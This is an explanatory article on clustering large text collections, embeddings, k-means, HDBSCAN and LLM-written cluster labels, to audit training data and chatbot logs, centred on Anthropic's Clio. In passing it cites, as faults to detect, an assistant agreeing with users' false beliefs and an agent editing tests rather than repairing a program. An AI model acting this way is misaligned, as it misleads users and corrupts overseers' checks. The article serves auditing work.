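# Clustering large text collections to find unwanted model behaviour and biased training data

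## What clustering a text collection can reveal

Clustering groups texts by similarity, without predefined labels. Researchers use it and related methods to look for faults in training data and model output when the collections are too large to read. In one audit, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched 10,000 examples from the training data of the language model Tulu-3 and found mathematics prompts whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model had learned the phrase and also used it in answers to some programming questions.

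The most obvious way to audit a text collection, or corpus, is to read some of it, but model providers handle millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio*. Reading a random sample helps to find common faults but is of little use for rare ones. If one text in 10,000 has some defect, a person who reads 1,000 random texts has roughly a 10 per cent chance of seeing even one case (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095), and would probably dismiss a single case as a one-off mistake.

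Keyword search covers the whole corpus in seconds, but the auditor has to know which words to search for, and many unwanted behaviours have no fixed wording. A model can flatter its users in thousands of different phrases, for example. A classifier trained on a set list of categories, such as spam or threats, handles varied wording better, but somebody still has to write the list. Similarly, Tamkin and colleagues point out that benchmarks test only for the issues that somebody thought of. An auditor also can't just give the whole corpus to a language model and ask what is wrong, because it is generally more text than a model can take in at once. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) starts from this constraint.

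### Discovery, detection and explanation

Discovery means proposing patterns that nobody had specified, detection means counting a specified pattern, and explanation means showing what caused it. People often fail to distinguish these when they say that a method "found" a problem.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish detection, which takes a concept as input ("Does this text mention dogs?"), from discovery, which should return one as output ("What do the headlines that people click on have in common?"). The discovered concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, but the researcher could not have named it beforehand as the answer.

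The distinction between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones matters when judging a tool. Peng and colleagues defend the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activations as a few active features out of many thousands. SAEs had done badly in large tests. On 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In a separate test on 500 concepts, prompting a language model worked better than using an SAE. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority after results of this kind. Peng and colleagues reply that every one of these tasks supplied the concept in advance, so the results don't show whether SAEs can discover unknown concepts. That seems right, but they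 offer less evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery. They describe two projects in detail, and Movva, a co-author, led one of them.

Discovery is also harder to evaluate. An auditor can measure precision, the share of reported findings that are true, by checking those findings. Measuring recall, the share of true problems that the method reports, would require a full list of the true problems, which nobody has for a real corpus. Researchers can partly address this by planting known patterns in the corpus and checking whether the method finds them.

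Explaining why a model has a habit takes still more evidence. If the habit shows up in both the training data and the model's output, the data may have caused it, or the model may have picked it up somewhere else. The direct test is to remove or alter the suspect examples, retrain the model and compare the results. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses heat maps of test prompts against training examples, where clusters link a behaviour, such as a formatting habit, to a group of examples. The same clusters appeared in eight fresh random samples of 500 prompts by 500 examples, so they are not an accident of sampling, but their stability alone does not establish that those examples caused the behaviour.

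Social scientists encountered a related problem earlier. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) warn in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that an analyst who discovers a category in some texts and then estimates an effect on the same texts can mistake noise for an effect. They recommend using one part of the corpus to discover categories and the other to measure effects.

### What goes into the corpus

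Auditors can cluster the data from any stage of a language model's training, as well as the output it produces once people use it. Pretraining uses a vast quantity of general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train it further on preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one marked as better. The output from use includes transcripts, which are full records of the messages, reasoning and tool calls in one conversation or task.

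| Corpus | One text | A problem that could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining documents | A web page or a code file | Some groups of people turn up mostly next to insults |
| SFT examples | A prompt and a response to imitate | A stock phrase accompanies one format of prompt |
| Preference data | Two responses, one marked as better | The more heavily formatted response wins whatever it contains |
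| Evaluation sets | A test question and its answer | Hundreds of near-identical questions let one skill decide the score |
| Usage logs | A conversation with a user | Many accounts request the same kind of spam |
| Agent transcripts | A record of one task | The agent edits the tests instead of repairing the program |

Researchers have found some of these problems in practice. In 5,000 internet comments, Jiang and colleagues found that offensive language was associated with mentions of race, gender and religion. Tamkin and colleagues found a network of automated accounts using Anthropic's Claude to write spam for search engines. A person reading just one of those conversations would have had little reason to worry, because the signs of abuse were the number of conversations and their similarity.

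### Six conversations, two groupings

Suppose a usage log holds six conversations, and in each of them the user has got something wrong.

| | Topic | The user's mistake | The assistant's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tax | Believes that cash income never needs declaring | Agrees |
| 2 | Tax | Fills in last year's form | Corrects the user |
| 3 | Cooking | Plans to eat rice left out overnight | Agrees |
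| 4 | Cooking | Doubles the oven temperature to halve the baking time | Corrects the user |
| 5 | Programming | Stores passwords as plain text | Agrees |
| 6 | Programming | Blames the compiler for a misspelt variable | Corrects the user |

Someone who wants to know what people ask about would make three groups: 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. Someone who wants to know how the assistant behaves would put 1, 3 and 5 in one group and 2, 4 and 6 in another. Both groupings are accurate, but only the second reveals the fault. Grouping by topic puts one good response and one bad one in each group, so the bad ones look like isolated mistakes.

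Software makes such groups from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. The lists are long: a small embedding model called MiniLM, which Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, used, gives 384 numbers per text. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

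cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

Suppose a toy embedding has four numbers, one each for tax, cooking and programming, and a fourth that is +1 if the assistant agrees with the mistake and −1 if it corrects it. Topic tends to affect most of the words in a conversation, so the number for a conversation's topic is 3. Conversation 1 becomes (3, 0, 0, 1), conversation 2 becomes (3, 0, 0, −1) and conversation 3 becomes (0, 3, 0, 1). The cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 between conversations 1 and 2, but only 1/10 = 0.1 between 1 and 3, so a clustering algorithm will group 1 with 2. If the three topic numbers are removed, the similarity becomes −1 between 1 and 2 and 1 between 1 and 3, so the same algorithm groups the conversations by behaviour.

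In a real embedding, no single number represents tax or agreement, so an analyst cannot remove either one by deleting a number. The analyst can instead extract one attribute of each text, called a facet, such as how the model responded, and embed only that. Another option is to use the latents of an SAE, which are its individual dimensions. Each latent usually has a short description of the texts that activate it, and the analyst can keep the relevant latents and drop the rest. Jiang and colleagues did this with 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject (time and distance, money, counting objects). When the researchers kept only the latents related to reasoning, the solutions were grouped by how they were written, with those that used "first" and "then" separated from those that went straight to the calculation.

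A cluster is only a set of texts, so someone has to describe what they have in common. Usually a language model writes this cluster description, which for conversations 1, 3 and 5 might be "the assistant accepts a false belief". The researcher can then count how often the pattern occurs by using an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether a text has a stated property. This step moves the work from discovery to detection. Researchers cannot determine from the log why the assistant accepts the belief.

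The example is invented, but statisticians have long had the same trouble with real data. In *What are the true clusters?*, Hennig (2015) argues that what counts as a true cluster depends on the context and the aim, and he asks researchers to state which characteristics they want their clusters to have. He adds that a real category need not form a cluster. Men and women, for example, may answer an attitude survey in much the same way. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) notes that 30 of its 42 data sets came with a supposedly true classification, but nothing guaranteed that those classes matched any pattern in the data. People aren't a neutral standard either. Miller and Alexander cite research in which people mostly sort along a single dimension, and their experience influences which one they choose.

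The findings can be right or wrong however the analyst groups the texts. For example, the grouping does not change whether the assistant agreed with the user in conversation 3. Egami and colleagues also hold that there is no single correct way to categorise texts, but they still expect a label to fit well enough that a reader who goes from it to the texts should not be surprised by them.

### From word counts to written descriptions

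The early systems counted words. Probabilistic latent semantic analysis appeared in 1999 and latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which became the standard topic model, in 2003. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words, so the probability of word w in document d is

p(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d, k) φ(k, w)

where θ(d, k) is the share of topic k in the document and φ(k, w) is the probability of the word within that topic. The analyst chooses the number of topics beforehand and gets back lists of words to interpret. Word order plays no part. With enough conversations like the six above, LDA might well separate tax from cooking, but it would have little to go on for the assistant's agreement, which has no vocabulary of its own.

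Embeddings eased that dependence on shared words. BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022) embeds the documents, clusters the embeddings and labels each cluster with its characteristic words. Miller and Alexander compared this general approach with older ones on 38,639 short Twitter biographies. They made ten clusters with LDA, ten with doc2vec (an older embedding method that learns only from the corpus at hand) and ten with MiniLM. They also made ten at random as a control, because people readily see patterns in noise. They then asked 39 people to name and rate the clusters. The MiniLM clusters were easier to interpret than those from LDA or doc2vec.

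Keyword labels left a lot of interpretation to the analyst, and automatic scores for cluster quality could disagree badly with human judgement, a problem that *Concept Induction* (2024) raises in introducing its system, LLooM. In later pipelines, including LLooM, Clio and TopicGPT, language models write the descriptions. Clio clusters embeddings first and then has a model title the clusters, while in TopicGPT a model proposes the categories itself.

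Topic descriptions can be readable without being informative. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025), Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues had 120 people answer questions about a corpus using different tools. People tended to give better answers with language-model systems than with LDA, but on specialised material the systems' topics were often too generic to be informative. TopicGPT, one of the language-model systems, produced only four topics for 2,000 invented science-fiction summaries built around 16 themes. On summaries of bills from the US Congress, TopicGPT and LDA were roughly comparable in number of topics (73 and 65), and LDA's groups matched the official categories more closely (a purity of 0.70 against 0.52, where 1 would mean that no group mixed categories). *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) cites this work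 for the view that neither kind of tool clearly performs better.

Newer systems have since done better on standard tests. LDA and BERTopic are now only of historical interest for auditing language models, though social scientists and humanities scholars still use topic models widely. Löwe and Silcock include both among their baselines. In their system, one language model directs several others, which draft categories, merge them and test them on unseen texts. Across seven benchmarks, it beat the strongest earlier method by 47 per cent on the average adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement with known labels. The labels record, for example, the intent behind a banking query or the topic of a newsgroup post. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such labels, so the size of that gain may not carry over.

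## Embedding, grouping and describing the texts

Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use its model Claude, follows the same sequence of steps as most similar tools. It samples conversations, extracts a facet from each one, embeds the facets and groups the embeddings. A language model then describes each group, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, and an analyst explores the result on a map. Tamkin and colleagues published the prompts and most of the settings, so readers can follow a text through every step.

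One Clio example comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A user asked, in broken English, how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model. Claude summarised this as a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption. Clio placed the summary in a cluster about technical guidance on developing language models, then placed that cluster under a broader one on machine learning, and that one under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A question about which concepts are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" got the same top-level title. The title is accurate for both, but an auditor would learn very little from it.

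### Which texts, and how much of each

A simple random sample keeps the proportions of the corpus, but the analyst still has to decide what to sample. For a general survey of a million conversations, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly, so long and short ones had the same chance of selection. To compare languages, they sampled individual model outputs and kept the latest sampled output from each conversation, along with everything before it. This makes a conversation with 20 outputs roughly 20 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one. Sampling conversations suits questions about how common a type of conversation is, while sampling outputs is closer to what an auditor needs to estimate how much of the model's output has some fault.

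Small groups get few texts in a random sample. A stratified sample fixes this by drawing a set number from each group, such as each language or each version of the model. To estimate how common something is overall, the analyst must then weight each group by its true size. Clustering each group separately also helps topics from small groups show up. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) separately clustered conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan, with 7.2 per cent of that country's 29,451 conversations. These translation conversations make up only about 1 per cent of the whole collection, so a single run on all four countries could easily have merged them into a general translation topic.

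Heavy users are another reason not to sample blindly. The median user in this collection had 60 conversations and the mean was 162, so the less active half of the users supplied at most 19 per cent of the conversations (626 × 60 / 202,590). An auditor who wants to know how many people encounter a problem should limit the number of conversations per user.

Analysts can also filter the corpus before clustering. Clio can filter by a keyword pattern, or have a model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics. Filtering leaves more clusters for the subject of interest, but the analyst has to know which subject to pick, which is also one of the difficulties with keyword search.

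The next choice is how much text to treat as one item. A whole conversation provides context but may cover several subjects. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's summaries, the main failure they found was that summaries of long conversations with several topics left out some of the user's requests. Single messages avoid this, but many make no sense alone, such as "now do the same for the second one". For training data, the natural unit is usually the prompt with its response, because that is the example the model learns from.

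Customer-support chats often contain several unrelated complaints, so the system described in *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) uses a language model to split each chat into separate concerns before clustering. This added two rounds of model calls. Finding the themes in the chats took about 90,000 calls and cost about $29, and turning the themes into concerns took about 45,000 calls and cost about $15.

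Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used different units of text for different questions. To keep the cost down, they identified the topic from only the first ten exchanges of each conversation, which works because users typically state their task early. To classify what the user was doing (asking for information, delegating a task or expressing feelings), they had a model label every user message, with the previous five turns as context. Using only the opening could miss faults that develop late, such as an assistant giving in after the user has repeated a false claim several times.

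### Raw text or a facet

Clio computes some facets of a conversation directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user is requesting, which languages appear, or how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5. For open-ended questions, the developers instruct the model to answer in English, in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. They also supply the start of the answer ("The user's overall request for the assistant is to"), so the summaries differ mainly in content rather than form.

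The question determines whether the clusters follow topic or behaviour, as in the six invented conversations of the previous section. A facet leaves out everything the question does not cover. For example, a two-sentence summary of what the user wanted would omit the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Jiang and colleagues found in Tulu-3's training data. Raw text is therefore the better input when the fault might lie in wording or formatting, and a facet is better when the auditor knows which aspect of the text matters but not what they will find.

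Summarising can also lose information that the analyst wanted to keep. Petukhova, Matos-Carvalho and Fachada (2024), in *Text Clustering with Large Language Model Embeddings*, had language models summarise 299 scientific abstracts and 333 web pages in up to five sentences, then clustered both the originals and the summaries. They compared the clusters with known topic labels using the adjusted Rand index (1 is perfect, and random groups get about 0). With OpenAI's embeddings and summaries, the index fell from 0.59 for the original abstracts to 0.53 for their summaries, and from 0.79 to 0.71 for the web pages. With Falcon, a much weaker model, it fell from 0.39 to 0.03 for the abstracts.

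That is some evidence against summarising by default, although the texts were fairly short and the summaries were general ones written by models that are now old. The comparison doesn't test Clio's reason for using facets, which is to remove the aspects of a text that would otherwise produce the wrong groups.

### Comparing embeddings

Clio embeds its facets with all-mpnet-base-v2, a freely available model that returns 768 numbers per text. Petukhova and colleagues compared the same model, which they list as "BERT", with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, embeddings from two general language models (Llama 2 and Falcon), and TF-IDF, which weights each word by how often it occurs in a document and how rare it is in the corpus. The table gives the adjusted Rand index for each.

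| Corpus | TF-IDF | all-mpnet-base-v2 | OpenAI | Llama 2 7B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 scientific abstracts | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 333 web pages | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 18,846 newsgroup posts | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 10,917 news articles, 17 classes | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| The same articles, 109 classes | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
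| 8,654 Reuters stories | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

The two models built for embedding did much better than the two general language models, unsurprisingly, since the general models weren't trained to place similar texts close together. Clio's embedding model and OpenAI's each beat the other three times, and plain word weights beat Clio's model on the web pages. Larger models did not always score higher. On the abstracts, Llama 2 scored 0.09 with 7 billion parameters and 0.53 with 13 billion, but Falcon's score fell from 0.39 with 7 billion to 0.17 with 40 billion.

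These embeddings are several years old, so their ranking is of little use now. The variation between corpora is probably the more lasting result, and it suggests trying two or three embeddings on a small labelled sample of the texts in question. The figures in the table are somewhat higher than an auditor should expect, because they come from whichever clustering algorithm agreed best with the labels, and an auditor has no labels for choosing an algorithm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella chose Google's gemini-embedding-001, which represents each text as 3,072 numbers, for its quality across languages.

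### Grouping with k-means

Clio groups its embeddings with k-means. The analyst picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm tries to place k centres so that the texts lie close to them. Formally, it minimises

J = Σⱼ Σ_{x in Cⱼ} ‖x − μⱼ‖²

where Cⱼ is the set of texts in cluster j and μⱼ is the centre of that cluster, the average of its members. The algorithm alternates between assigning each text to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its texts.

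Suppose the embeddings have only two numbers each and there are six texts, at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (5,5), (5,6) and (6,5). Take k = 2 and start with the centres at (0,0) and (5,5). The first three texts are nearest to the first centre, and the last three are nearest to the second. For example, (1,0) is at a squared distance of 1 from (0,0) and 16 + 25 = 41 from (5,5). The sum of the squared distances from each text to its centre is J = 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4.

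Now each centre moves to the average of its texts:

μ₁ = ((0 + 0 + 1)/3, (0 + 1 + 0)/3) = (1/3, 1/3)

μ₂ = ((5 + 5 + 6)/3, (5 + 6 + 5)/3) = (16/3, 16/3)

J falls to 8/3, or about 2.67. When the algorithm reassigns the texts, none changes cluster, so it stops. Neither step can increase J, so the algorithm always stops eventually, but a bad starting point may lead to a poor grouping. Analysts usually run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest J.

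The formula uses squared distance, whereas the previous section measured closeness by cosine similarity. Both measures rank pairs of texts by closeness in the same order if the analyst first scales every embedding to length 1, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did, because then ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

K-means is fast enough for millions of texts, and it did well in a comparison by Petukhova and colleagues. They tested two versions of it alongside hierarchical, spectral and fuzzy clustering on 30 pairings of a corpus with an embedding. One of the two k-means versions matched the labels best in 17 of the pairings. They gave every algorithm the correct number of clusters, which makes the task easier than a real audit.

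K-means always returns k clusters, whether or not the corpus contains separate groups. Tamkin and colleagues think that conversations vary continuously rather than forming separate groups, and that k-means works "surprisingly well" for marking out neighbourhoods of similar conversations. Two neighbouring clusters may therefore describe the same behaviour, so the size of a single cluster can understate how common the behaviour is.

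### Density-based clustering

K-means also assigns every text to a cluster, even a text that resembles none of the others. If a seventh text lies at (3,3), well away from both groups, it joins the upper cluster because that centre is slightly nearer. This moves the cluster's centre from (5.33, 5.33) to (4.75, 4.75).

HDBSCAN, the usual alternative, groups texts in dense regions and marks the rest as outliers. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) applies it to chatbot conversations and gives the distance on which it rests:

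d_mreach(a, b) = max{d(a, b), core_k(a), core_k(b)}

Here core_k(a) is the distance from a to its k-th nearest neighbour (this k is unrelated to the number of clusters). A text in a sparse region has a large core distance, so the formula places it far from every other text, and it can't link two separate groups.

In the example with seven texts and k = 2, any two members of the same group of three are 1.41 apart by this measure. The text at (3,3) is 3.61 from its second-nearest neighbour, so by this measure it is at least 3.61 from every other text. HDBSCAN links the texts into a tree and tracks how the tree breaks up as the maximum permitted distance shrinks. Just below 3.61, it splits into two groups of three and one isolated text. If the analyst sets the minimum cluster size to three, HDBSCAN reports two clusters and one outlier.

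Density is difficult to estimate when each text is represented by hundreds of numbers, because most pairs of texts are about equally far apart. Analysts therefore often start by running UMAP, an algorithm that links each text to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the texts in a few dimensions so that linked texts stay close together. This makes dense regions easier to find, but it adds settings to tune and distorts distances between texts that are not neighbours.

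Marking outliers keeps unrelated texts out of a cluster, which should make the cluster easier to describe, but HDBSCAN can leave out a large share of the texts. In *Experiments on Generalizability of BERTopic on Multi-Domain Short Text* (2022), it classed about 74 per cent of students' comments on their courses as outliers, which made it unsuitable for a university that wanted to take account of every comment. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, HDBSCAN initially left out 39.7 per cent of comments and 49.9 per cent of posts. The researchers then assigned each of these to the nearest topic. This covers every text, but it restores the forced assignments that HDBSCAN was meant to avoid, and about half of the posts got their topic this way.

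For an audit, the outliers may be the most interesting texts. An analyst who uses HDBSCAN should at least read a random sample of them, or cluster them again separately.

### How many clusters

J does not help in choosing the number of clusters, k, because it keeps falling as k grows. In the six-text example, the lowest J is 2.67 with two clusters, 1.83 with three and zero with six.

A more common guide is the silhouette score. For each text, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), so it is close to 1 for a text that sits well inside a separate cluster and close to 0 for a text on a boundary. In the six-text example, the text at (0,0) has a = 1 and b ≈ 7.56, so it scores 0.87. Real corpora give much lower values. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* tried between 5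 and 50 broad groups of topics and kept the numbers with the highest silhouette, 48 for comments and 9 for posts. These scored only 0.160 and 0.130, so the groups are weakly separated.

A high silhouette score can also be misleading. In the summarising experiment by Petukhova and colleagues, the highest score (0.548) came from web pages that Llama 2 had summarised. The adjusted Rand index for those clusters was 0.04, so they were well separated but barely matched the labelled topics. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALLIOPE* that the score usually relies on the same embeddings that produced the clusters, so it is likely to look favourable whether or not the clusters are useful.

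Analysts often choose the number of clusters, k, based on the cluster size they want. Tamkin and colleagues vary k with the number of conversations but do not publish the values, because someone running a coordinated campaign could use them to work out how much activity would go unnoticed. Their cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster. *Urania* (2025), which describes a version of Clio with formal privacy guarantees, sets k to average about 150 conversations per cluster. At those sizes, a sample of 100,000 conversations produces between about 670 and 1,000 clusters, and a behaviour that occurs in only ten conversations is unlikely to get its own cluster.

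A larger k gives narrower clusters and more specific descriptions, but it also splits single behaviours across several clusters and gives the analyst more to read. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella first made 500 small clusters per country, so that "debugging Python code for web scraping" would not be absorbed into a general programming cluster, and then merged the centres of similar clusters until they had between 36 and 53 topics. They decided when to stop by looking at the tree of merges and aiming for about 50 topics, which they acknowledge is a matter of judgement.

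With HDBSCAN, the analyst sets a minimum cluster size and the algorithm determines the number of clusters. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) reports six runs on 270,929 texts from Reddit, with between 10 and 15 topics requested. Five runs returned exactly the same six clusters, one of them for outliers. The run with 12 topics requested returned 12 clusters and more than three times as many outliers (14,015 against 3,956). The paper interprets the five matching runs as confirmation of a single stable solution, and explains that only the most prominent groups survive when the minimum size is proportional to the corpus. The 12-topic run is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. Even if the result were stable, five usable topics would be too coarse for finding faults.

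### Length, language and duplicates

Clustering responds to whatever varies most between embeddings, and that may be something the analyst doesn't care about.

Very short texts contain little to embed. Messages such as "thanks" and "continue" tend to end up together because they are brief, whatever the conversation was about. In the study of students' comments, both algorithms produced less coherent topics for short documents, as measured by how often a topic's main words occur together. The score fell less with k-means (from 0.058 to −0.023) than with HDBSCAN (from 0.080 to −0.065). Over the whole university's comments, however, k-means topics were less coherent than HDBSCAN topics (0.032 against 0.091). Embedding models also have a maximum input length and cut off any text beyond it, so the embedding of a long transcript may describe only its beginning.

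Language can have the same effect as topic did in the previous section's example. If an embedding model places all Portuguese texts near one another, a behaviour that occurs in both English and Portuguese will appear as two clusters. Clio largely avoids this by having Claude write every summary in English before embedding. This depends on Claude understanding all the languages equally well, and Tamkin and colleagues found similar accuracy across the 15 they tested. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella instead embedded the original text with a multilingual model. In their study, 5 to 9 per cent of conversations in each country were left without a topic. These were typically very short, off-topic, full of code or mixed several languages. An auditor who reports percentages by topic should say how many texts were left without one, since a fault that occurs mainly in mixed-language conversations would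 be left out with them.

Duplicates pull a k-means centre towards themselves. Suppose the text at (1,0) in the six-text example occurs 98 times instead of once. The lower cluster now has 100 members, and its centre moves from (0.33, 0.33) to (0.98, 0.01), very close to the repeated text. If a language model then describes the cluster from a random sample of 50 members, about 49 of them will be copies of that text. With HDBSCAN, enough copies form a dense cluster by themselves, because the distance between them is zero.

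Removing duplicates can discard useful evidence, though. Repetition exposed the spam accounts on Claude, and a training set that contains one example a thousand times has a fault worth reporting. A reasonable compromise is to keep one copy of each text for clustering and record how many copies there were.

### Describing each cluster

To describe a cluster, Clio gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that are closest to its centre. Claude writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words that fits the summaries in the cluster and distinguishes them from the outside ones. Without the outside summaries, several neighbouring clusters might all get the title "Help with programming". The prompt also discourages vague titles, because "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" is more useful to a safety team than a general reference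 to writing.

Other systems select the members differently. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) gives the model the texts closest to the centre and examples from neighbouring clusters, and has it write rules for what belongs in the cluster and what doesn't. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) compares two ways of describing groups of scientific papers, either giving the model all the records in each group or having it first select the most relevant ones and write the description from those. In the study of the agents' social network, the model received only a list of keywords and an excerpt from one representative text.

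For an audit, a random sample has a clear advantage. If 10 of a cluster's 100 members share a fault, a random sample of 50 will contain about five of them, which may be enough for the model to mention the fault. The 50 members closest to the centre are the most typical and may include none. Selecting the most relevant records can also miss the faulty texts, because the model decides what is relevant before anyone knows what the fault is.

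A cluster description can sound convincing but be too vague to identify its cluster. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* tests for this by giving a language model all 64 cluster descriptions and a text that wasn't used to write them, and asking it to pick the matching description. The model picked correctly 56 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent by chance. The descriptions were clearly informative, and the errors came from either poor descriptions or overlapping clusters.

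Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a second model to check the cluster labels. GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled the doubtful ones or flagged their clusters as mixtures. The researchers then moved conversations from flagged clusters to the most similar remaining topic, if they were similar enough, and reviewed the labels themselves. Using models from two companies means that neither model checks its own labels, although both can still make the same mistake.

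### The hierarchy and the map

Nobody wants to read a thousand cluster titles in a row, so Clio arranges them in levels. The sizes of the levels follow a constant ratio:

n_l / n_{l−1} = (n_top / n_base)^{1/(L−1)}

where n_l is the number of clusters at level l and L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the base, 10 at the top and three levels, the ratio is (10/1000)^{1/2} = 0.1, which puts 100 clusters on the middle level.

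To build each level, Clio embeds the titles and descriptions of the clusters in the level below and uses k-means to sort them into neighbourhoods of about 40, since the full list might not fit into a prompt. Claude proposes broader titles for each neighbourhood and removes duplicates between neighbourhoods. It then assigns every lower cluster to the best parent, using a randomly ordered list so that a parent's position does not influence the choice. Finally, Claude renames each parent to fit the clusters assigned to it. Tamkin and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN and other standard algorithms for this step, but found that they gave worse results.

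Clio's map uses UMAP to place each conversation in two dimensions. Clio clusters the full 768-dimensional embeddings, so the map has no effect on the clusters. A gap between two groups on the map is weak evidence that they differ, because UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than long distances.

Colouring the map is probably the most useful feature for an audit. An analyst can cluster conversations by what the user requested, then colour the map by another facet, such as the concern score or the share of refusals. In the six-conversation example, this would show that the assistant accepts false beliefs in half of the conversations on every topic, without a second clustering. Colouring only works for attributes that the analyst thought to extract.

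### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, using Anthropic's prices in 2024.

| Step | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facets | Claude 3 Haiku | 130 million | 10 million | $45.00 |
| Describing clusters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 million | 50,000 | $3.75 |
| Building the hierarchy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18,000 | 600 | $0.06 |
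| Total | | | | $48.81 |

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The estimate assumes that a conversation has 1,000 tokens, the extraction prompt 300 and the summary 100. Facet extraction accounts for 92 per cent of the total cost because it is the only one of these steps in which a language model reads every conversation. Extracting a second facet in a separate pass would therefore nearly double the cost, while doubling the number of clusters would add only a few dollars.

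The two smaller figures look too low for the paper's procedure. Describing each of 1,000 clusters from 100 summaries of 100 tokens takes 10 million input tokens rather than 1 million, which would add $27 and bring the total to about $76. The figure for the hierarchy is also doubtful, since assigning 1,000 clusters to parents one at a time takes far more than 18,000 tokens. The paper calls its estimate rough, and even at twice the estimate a run would cost about a tenth of a cent per conversation. Agent transcripts can be far longer than 1,000 tokens, and the cost of extraction rises in proportion to their length.

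### Errors at each stage

Each step can introduce errors that carry over into later steps. When Claude extracts a facet, it may invent details, misread slang, or miss sarcasm and references to recent news. Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 93 per cent accurate for random conversations and 98 per cent for conversations that a safety filter had flagged. The model that later describes the cluster receives only these summaries, so it cannot correct errors in them.

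Grouping works least well for conversations that fit several categories and rare topics that fit none, because k-means assigns every conversation to a single cluster. The researchers reviewed 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3 per cent of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. Most of these errors were subtle, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies.

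Cluster descriptions can be too broad for their members, or focus on one theme and omit others. The reviewers judged 99 per cent of titles accurate for clusters of random conversations and 96 per cent for clusters of flagged ones. In the flagged clusters, the usual fault was too generic a name for the type of harm. Grouping clusters into a hierarchy makes titles broader still. In a test on invented conversations, Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

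These error rates are low, and in an overall test Clio recovered the known topics of invented conversations with 94 per cent accuracy. But the reviewers were studying their own company's system, and they checked only whether each title was accurate, which is a lenient test. "Help with programming" would be an accurate title for a cluster in which the assistant recommends insecure code. An auditor also needs to know whether the title mentions what is wrong, which these checks did not measure.

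### Doing without embeddings

Most changes since Clio appeared in 2024 have kept its structure and replaced individual parts, such as the embedding model or the check on labels. In the customer-support system, a language model also splits clusters that are too broad and merges similar ones. It assigns new concerns to existing clusters without a complete rerun.

Cohen and colleagues at Google remove the embeddings altogether. They argue that systems like Clio lose information needlessly, because a language model writes a detailed summary, the embedding reduces it to a fixed-length list of numbers, and another language model then has to work out what the texts in each group have in common. They add that embedding models have trouble with topics that emerged after the models were trained. Their system, Calliope, uses a language model to propose topics from the most frequent keywords in the corpus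 and then assign each summary to one of those topics.

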